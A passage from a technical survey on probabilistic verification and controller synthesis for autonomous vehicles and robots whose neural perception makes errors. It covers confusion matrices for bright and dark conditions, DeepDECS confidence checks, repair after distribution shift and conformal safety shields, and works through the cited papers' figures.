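Even 39% is far too high for a real vehicle. To bring it down to 1%, the perception layer would have to wrongly report no obstacle for at most about one obstacle in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent images of obstacles with no such error.

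A single "unknown" column also doesn't show what the perception layer is unsure about. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), perception returns a set of possible states, and the matrix has a column for each set. An agent could then respond differently to "obstacle or shadow" and to "shadow or clear road".

### Separate models for bright and dark

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that conditions stay the same. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and built a confusion matrix for each group. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. In the dark images, when the aircraft was centred and heading straight, the network classified it as heading left 621 times and classified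 it correctly only 499 times.

They then computed the probability of an error over two periods of 20 steps. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and they assumed the worst starting position for the remaining cases.

| First period | Second period | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
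| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| pooled | pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model uses one matrix for all the images, as the 2023 study did. Its answer is ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the correct value for the dark. An operator who had separate figures for bright and dark conditions could allow the system to run only in good light.

Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any order of conditions. They look for a set of starting situations with two properties. From any of them, one period in either light leads to an error with probability at most ε, and if there is no error, the aircraft ends the period in the same set. After k periods the probability of an error is then at most

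1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For TaxiNet, they found such a set with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after five periods. The bound may be much higher than the true probability and is useful mainly when ε is small. In bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, which gives a bound of about 5% after five periods.

The conditions can also be types of track segment rather than kinds of weather. For a simulated race car, Watson and colleagues built one model for each type. The worst-case error probability was 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns.

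The method needs labelled images for every condition, and someone has to think of the conditions beforehand. It also treats the change from bright to dark as abrupt, although dusk is gradual. The researchers advise treating the high error probabilities with caution because their vehicle models are very simple.

### Testing the model in a new place

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, ask whether a model built in one environment still describes the system in another. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, they first represent each error rate as an interval instead of a single probability, and the model checker computes the worst case. Then they collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals.

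For the vehicle, suppose the model allows the perception layer to deny between 0% and 1% of obstacles. In a new town, the engineer photographs 100 obstacles. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the data change the picture as follows:

| Denials among 100 obstacles | Probability that the true rate is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 3 | 2% |

The final guarantee has two layers, a computed safety figure and the probability that this figure applies to the new town. With three denials, the engineer could say only that this probability is 2%. Even a perfect result on 100 obstacles leaves considerable doubt.

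Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a point whose position it can only estimate. The model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. In four tests without a shift, the agent always succeeded, and the probability that the model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten tests with a strong shift, the agent succeeded between 2.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the probability that the model still applied was 0.0000 in every test.

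The separation is perfect, but the test was easy because the researchers left out smaller shifts, which they were not sure the model still covered. Light mist on a familiar road would be one such shift. They also summarised each test by the median over all the model's states, so up to half of the states may fit worse than the reported figure. Their theorem covers a stricter version that uses the worst state, but in practice a few states with little data would dominate the result.

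The guarantee is also sensitive to how finely the engineer divides the space. In a small experiment, reducing the tile width from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%. Finer tiles make the model larger and require more data, since the method estimates each tile's error rates separately.

### Belief-desire-intention agents with uncertain eyesight

Probabilistic model checkers can also handle BDI agents, though none of these controllers is one. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), a translator turns an agent program into a PRISM model within tens of milliseconds. The model has a variable for every belief and every plan, and it reproduces each reasoning cycle in two steps, updating the beliefs and then the plans that depend on them.

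Archibald and colleagues do something similar for their pipeline-inspecting submarine. It sees better near the seabed, but seaweed there can block the thrusters. In their model, each stage of the mission has these chances of going well:

| Distance from the seabed | Scan finds the pipeline | Thrusters survive the survey | Report gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| medium | 60% | 80% | 80% |
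| near | 90% | 60% | 70% |

The submarine may choose a different distance for each stage. The model is therefore a Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which some choices remain open, and PRISM computes the highest and lowest probabilities over all possible choices. The highest probability of completing the mission is 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), which the submarine achieves by scanning near the seabed and surveying far from it.

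This product has no factor for the report because the program counts the mission as complete once the agent has tried to send it. The highest probability that the agent ends up believing that it has found the pipeline, that its thrusters work and that it has sent the report is 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An engineer who checked only whether the plans ran to the end would overestimate the mission's success.

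The lowest probability of completing the mission is 0 because a successful scan can leave the agent without a belief it needs to continue. The agent stores whole numbers as evidence for and against each belief, and holds the belief only if the evidence for it is greater. If the two are equal, it believes neither the statement nor its opposite. At the start, the evidence that it has found the pipeline is 0 for and 3 against. A successful scan from far away adds 3 in favour, which produces a tie. The survey plans require the belief `pipe_found`, so none of them applies and the mission fails. The weight of a piece of evidence, like a threshold, therefore determines whether a correct detection becomes a belief.

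The programmer chooses these weights, which are not probabilities. Archibald and colleagues prefer them because some uncertainty is hard to express as an exact probability. But a network's measured error rates are probabilities, so the engineer would need a rule for converting them into weights.

The submarine model also has no variable for whether the pipeline is there. The 90% is the probability that a scan strengthens the belief `pipe_found`, so a false detection would count as a success. To find out how often the vehicle drives into an obstacle, an engineer has to model the true state of the road as well as the agent's beliefs, as Badithela and colleagues do for the pavement. Each added variable makes the model larger. As Archibald and colleagues gave a drone more patches of land to survey, the time to build the model grew from a few seconds to a couple of hours, although checking a property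 afterwards took less than a hundredth of a second.

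## Can a controller be built to use the threshold's verdict?

The calculations in the previous section start from a finished controller and give the probability that perception errors make it fail. An engineer can also measure the errors first and then search for a controller that handles them. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called DeepDECS. Its controllers receive the network's predicted class and whether the confidence reached 0.8.

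Their main example is a simulated robot that travels between waypoints, for instance to carry goods in a warehouse. Another moving machine may cross its path. At each waypoint, a network uses the other machine's position, speed and heading to predict whether the two are on a collision course. The controller then decides whether to wait or proceed. The robot should have at least a 90% chance of avoiding a collision and lose as little time as possible. Collisions cause damage and delay but are not catastrophic.

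### From a test set to a controller

DeepDECS has three stages:

1. Run the network on labelled test inputs, with its scores adjusted by temperature scaling. An input passes if its largest adjusted score is at least 0.8. Build one confusion matrix for the inputs that pass and another for those that fail.
2. Take a Markov chain that describes the robot with perfect perception. A software tool adds the predicted class and the pass or fail to each state, with the measured probabilities. The chain still tracks whether the robot is really on a collision course, but the controller's choices can depend only on what the network and the check report.
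3. Search for a good controller. The robot's controller has four open parameters, the probabilities of waiting after each combination of prediction and verdict. Calinescu and colleagues try every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 controllers, and PRISM calculates the risk and the travel time for each.

The search discards controllers that miss the 90% requirement. It then keeps the Pareto-optimal ones from the rest, which are those that no other controller beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The engineer picks one of these.

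The method accepts other checks. The second check in the experiments tests local robustness, and passes an input only if no change smaller than a fixed distance can alter the predicted class. With n checks, there are up to 2ⁿ confusion matrices.

### What a pass is worth

For the confidence check, Calinescu and colleagues publish these counts for the robot:

| Check | Truth | Network predicts a collision | Network predicts no collision |
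|---|---|---|---|
| passed | collision course | 2,302 | 180 |
| passed | no collision course | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| failed | collision course | 2,786 | 353 |
| failed | no collision course | 8,447 | 8,571 |

Of the 49,000 inputs, 28,843 pass. The network is right on 95% of those and on 56% of the rest, so the check seems to work well. But a controller sees a prediction, not the truth, and the reliability of each prediction has to be calculated from the columns of the table:

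| What the controller receives | Cases | Prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| "collision", passed | 3,568 | 64.5% |
| "collision", failed | 11,233 | 24.8% |
| "no collision", passed | 25,275 | 99.3% |
| "no collision", failed | 8,924 | 96.0% |

A "collision" prediction that passes the check at 0.8 is right less than two thirds of the time, while a "no collision" prediction that fails the check is far more reliable.

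Even the best row would not be good enough for use on the road. In that row, 0.71% of the "no collision" predictions that pass the threshold are wrong. With the losses assumed for the vehicle, driving on therefore has an expected loss of 0.71, more than three times that of abstaining.

### Balanced training data and rare collisions

The 64.5% probably arose because collisions made up half of the data collected for training but only 11.5% of the test inputs (5,621 of 49,000). The class-frequency correction can test this explanation. The table below keeps the network's measured rates for each true class and changes only how common collision courses are. The middle column uses 25%, the figure in the robot's Markov chain.

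| Prediction | Right if 50% are collision courses | 25% | 11.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "collision", passed | 93% | 82% | 64.5% |
| "collision", failed | 72% | 46% | 25% |
| "no collision", passed | 95% | 98% | 99.3% |
| "no collision", failed | 76% | 90% | 96% |

In the balanced column, both kinds of prediction are right more than 80% of the time when they pass the threshold and less than 80% of the time when they fail it. A network calibrated on balanced data should behave this way, so the change in frequency is enough to explain the gap.

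This explanation may be incomplete. The paper describes the test set as one fifth of 20,000 balanced data points, held out from training. That would be 4,000 points, half of them collisions, which does not match the matrices. The paper does not explain where the 49,000 inputs came from or which data were used to set the robot's temperature. If the 49,000 inputs also include different kinds of encounter, part of the gap has another cause.

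### Why the controller tolerates miscalibrated confidence

DeepDECS uses the 0.8 threshold only to label each prediction as passed or failed, not as a probability. Its Markov chain contains the measured rate at which each label occurs. Of the 5,621 collision courses, 41.0% produce a passed "collision", 49.6% a failed "collision", 6.3% a failed "no collision" and 3.2% a passed "no collision". The chain includes the frequency of collisions as a separate number, so if only this frequency changes, the engineer can update it without measuring the network again.

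(The paper's worked example prints other fractions, such as 2,302/2,482, or 93%. They divide by the collision courses that passed instead of by all of them, so the four fractions add up to 200% and cannot be the transition probabilities that the paper's own formula defines. One numerator is also misprinted, as 242 instead of 180.)

With the correct rates, the robot's risk can be worked out by hand. At each waypoint, the other machine is nearby with probability 0.8, and a quarter of these encounters are collision courses. Let g be the share of collision courses on which the controller proceeds, and h the share of harmless encounters on which it proceeds. At each look, the robot

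- collides with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × g = 0.2g
- moves on safely with probability 0.2 + 0.6h
- otherwise waits five seconds and looks again.

The risk of a collision before the next waypoint is therefore

0.2g / (0.2 + 0.6h + 0.2g)

The trip itself takes 9.95 seconds, and a collision adds 2.57. Five simple rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | g | h | Collision risk | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
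| Never wait | 100% | 100% | 20% | 10.5 s |
| Wait only after a passed "collision" | 59.0% | 97.1% | 13.1% | 10.8 s |
| Wait after every "collision" | 9.5% | 77.6% | 2.8% | 12.3 s |
| Proceed only after a passed "no collision" | 3.2% | 57.9% | 1.2% | 14.0 s |
| Perfect perception | 0% | 100% | 0% | 11.2 s |

The second and fourth rules need the check. Without it, the robot could still lower its risk to 1.2% by waiting at random after most "no collision" predictions, but the average trip would take 22.6 seconds instead of 14.0. The check is therefore useful even though a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% probability.

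The chain covers only the trip to the next waypoint, but the paper states the 90% requirement for the whole journey. Over ten waypoints, a 1.2% risk per waypoint compounds to 11%, and a 2.8% risk to 25%. The chain also draws a new encounter after every wait, so it leaves out the repeated errors that are likely if the other machine is standing still.

A programmer could write the fourth rule as plans for a GWENDOLEN agent, if the perception layer adds `passed` or `failed` to the belief base together with the prediction:

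```
+!advance : { B no_collision, B passed } <- proceed;
+!advance : { B no_collision, B failed } <- wait;
+!advance : { B collision }              <- wait;
```

Many of the controllers that DeepDECS finds are harder to write this way because they wait with a probability such as 0.3, whereas a guard either succeeds or fails. The programmer would need another component to draw a random number and pass on the result as a belief.

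### Does another check ever make things worse?

Calinescu and colleagues prove that whatever a controller with a neural network achieves, some controller with perfect perception can achieve too. So if no controller with perfect perception can meet the requirements, an engineer can stop searching for one that uses the network. The reverse does not hold if two true classes can produce the same prediction and verdict, because the controller with the network then has to treat them alike.

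Their most useful theorem here is that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. To prove it, they take the best controller that doesn't use the check and have a copy make the same choices whether an input passes or fails. The matrices for passed and failed inputs add up to the original matrix. For example, the network recognised 2,302 collision courses that passed and 2,786 that failed, which add up to the original 5,088. The copy therefore behaves exactly like the old controller, so the search will find a controller at least as good.

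This holds even for a bad check. If a check passes mostly wrong predictions, the matrices show this, and the search relies on the predictions that failed the check instead. Calinescu and colleagues compare this with a weather forecast that is always wrong, whose regular users learn to take an umbrella when it predicts a dry day.

But the theorem compares controllers under one fixed set of error rates. Suppose the robot moves to a new warehouse, where confident mistakes are common:

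| In the new warehouse | "No collision", passed | "No collision", failed |
|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 30% | 5% |
| No collision course | 30% | 50% |

The rule that proceeds only after a passed "no collision" now has a collision risk of 13.6% and takes 16.7 seconds, compared with 9.3% and 11.9 seconds for the rule that ignores the check. Adding the check has made the robot slower and more dangerous. The theorem still holds because a controller that ignores the check is available. But the engineer had no reason to choose it, since the old data favoured the controller that uses the check.

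Small samples can mislead the search in the same way. DeepDECS treats the measured rates as exact, which is strictly correct only for an infinitely large test set. Five checks could divide the 5,621 collision courses into 32 groups averaging about 176 each. Among many candidate controllers, some will look good by luck. An engineer could guard against this by putting intervals around the rates, as Peper and colleagues do.

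The theorem also guarantees only that a good controller exists, not that a search will find it. The robot's search tries every combination on its grid, so it always includes the copy of the old controller. For larger problems, Calinescu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which finds close approximations and could miss that copy.

### Results for the robot and the driver

The second application is a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from data such as eye movement, heart rate and the car's speed. The controller chooses among eight combinations of light, sound and vibration alerts, including no alert. Over a 45-minute trip, it must keep the accumulated risk and the nuisance to the driver below set limits while minimizing both.

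To compare the checks, the researchers measured how far the best controllers were from those with perfect perception. They averaged the distance from each controller on the perfect-perception list to the nearest controller found. The figures below come from an earlier version of the work, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), which used fewer data points for the robot and a weaker safety requirement of 75%.

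| Checks used | Robot: distance from perfect | Driver: distance from perfect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 300 |
| confidence of at least 0.8 | 0.14 | 48 |
| local robustness | 0.13 | 78 |
| both | 0.11 | 41 |

The distances mix units such as seconds and probabilities, so they rank the options but cannot be converted into a number of avoided collisions. The 2024 paper ranks the options in the same order. The first check brings most of the improvement. In both applications, all inputs that passed one of the checks also passed the other, so adding the second check produced three groups of inputs instead of four.

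Calinescu and colleagues also built controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. For the robot, this made the predicted results too pessimistic, and only two of the controllers appeared to meet the 90% requirement. The reason is probably the network's false alarms. According to the published matrices, it predicts a collision in 39% of encounters when only 25% are collision courses, so treating its predictions as correct overestimates the danger. For the driver, none of the controllers appeared to stay within both limits, so an engineer who had not measured the network's errors might have given up on a task that DeepDECS could solve.

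The confidence check takes about 0.2 milliseconds per prediction. Running both checks on the driver's network takes 110 milliseconds, which is unimportant when the car has many seconds to detect an inattentive driver. A vehicle trying to detect obstacles while moving at 20 metres per second would travel 2.2 metres in that time.

In the earlier version, the researchers tested the robot's controllers on simulated journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The results came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer. This confirms that the model describes the simulator. The test provides no evidence about a real warehouse, because the training data came from the same simulator.

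### Repairing the controller after a shift

The 2024 paper lists unrepresentative test data as a key limitation, as when an outdoor vision system is trained in summer and used in snow. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, tested how much harm unrepresentative data does. They used the same robot task without the confidence check, so their controller receives only the predicted class.

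In their worked example, the network recognises 200 of 210 collision courses before the shift, but only 100 of 1,300 after it. They report that the probability of avoiding a collision falls from 93.51% to 78.78%.

Both figures can be reproduced exactly, but only by counting some safe trips as collisions. If the robot waits because of a collision course and then finds that the other machine has gone, the model still has the collision course stored and records a crash. The robot program printed in the DeepDECS paper keeps the old value in the same way, so its calculated risks may also be too high. Without these false crashes, the two probabilities are 98.7% and 79.1%, and the shift does more harm than Fan and Lin report.

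The real harm could be even greater. Collision courses made up 8% of the first test set and 52% of the second, but the model uses 25% for both. If 52% of encounters were collision courses, the robot would avoid a collision only 57% of the time.

Fan and Lin's remedy is to repeat the whole procedure while the robot is working. A monitor checks the network's recent predictions. If accuracy drops below 90%, or the robot becomes too slow or unsafe, a second copy of the system retrains the network on its mistakes, measures a new confusion matrix and searches for a new controller. Meanwhile, the first copy keeps the robot running. They compared this method with an unrepaired network and with random guessing over about 150,000 simulated steps. The network's first training data came from one tiny region of the possible inputs, so the shift was extreme. The new inputs were spread over the whole range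 in one experiment and drifted in the other.

| Inputs | System | Accuracy | Collisions avoided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | repaired | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 |
| Whole range | unrepaired | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Whole range | random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 |
| Drifting | repaired | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 |
| Drifting | unrepaired | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 |
| Drifting | random guessing | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 |

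The unrepaired network was more accurate than a coin toss but caused more collisions. A network can be fairly accurate by predicting "no collision" most of the time, whereas a coin toss predicts half of all collision courses and makes the robot wait more often.

The repaired system met the 90% requirement on average, though its performance fluctuated when the inputs drifted. If the retrained network is less than 80% accurate, the system goes back to the old network and controller, which the monitor has just flagged as inadequate. Stopping the robot or calling a person would be safer. The monitor also requires correct labels to identify wrong predictions, and outside a simulator those labels may be late or missing.

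### Replacing the verdict with a set of possibilities

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, by several of the DeepDECS researchers, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a set of possible states. The network returns a set that contains the true state with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. A "shield" then permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set, so the agent could not drive on if the set contained both "obstacle" and "shadow".

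The researchers build the shield as if perception were perfect. It permits an action in a state if the risk of reaching an unsafe state afterwards is at most λ, assuming the best possible choices from then on. They prove that with perfect perception, the total risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the system starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action. With λ = 0.01 and 30 steps, this limit is 26%.

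With a real network, the new shield is intended to give a weaker guarantee, which covers only the next action and assumes perfect perception afterwards. In tests on the aircraft taxiing system, it could lower the risk compared with a shield that relies on a single estimate.

The 95% is an average over inputs like those used for calibration. If 11.5% of inputs are collision courses, as in the robot's test set, the sets could leave out the true state in more than 40% of them and still contain it 95% of the time overall. A set can also be so large that no action is safe in all its states. The researchers suggest that the system then hand over to a person or shut down, and that engineers measure before deployment how often this happens.
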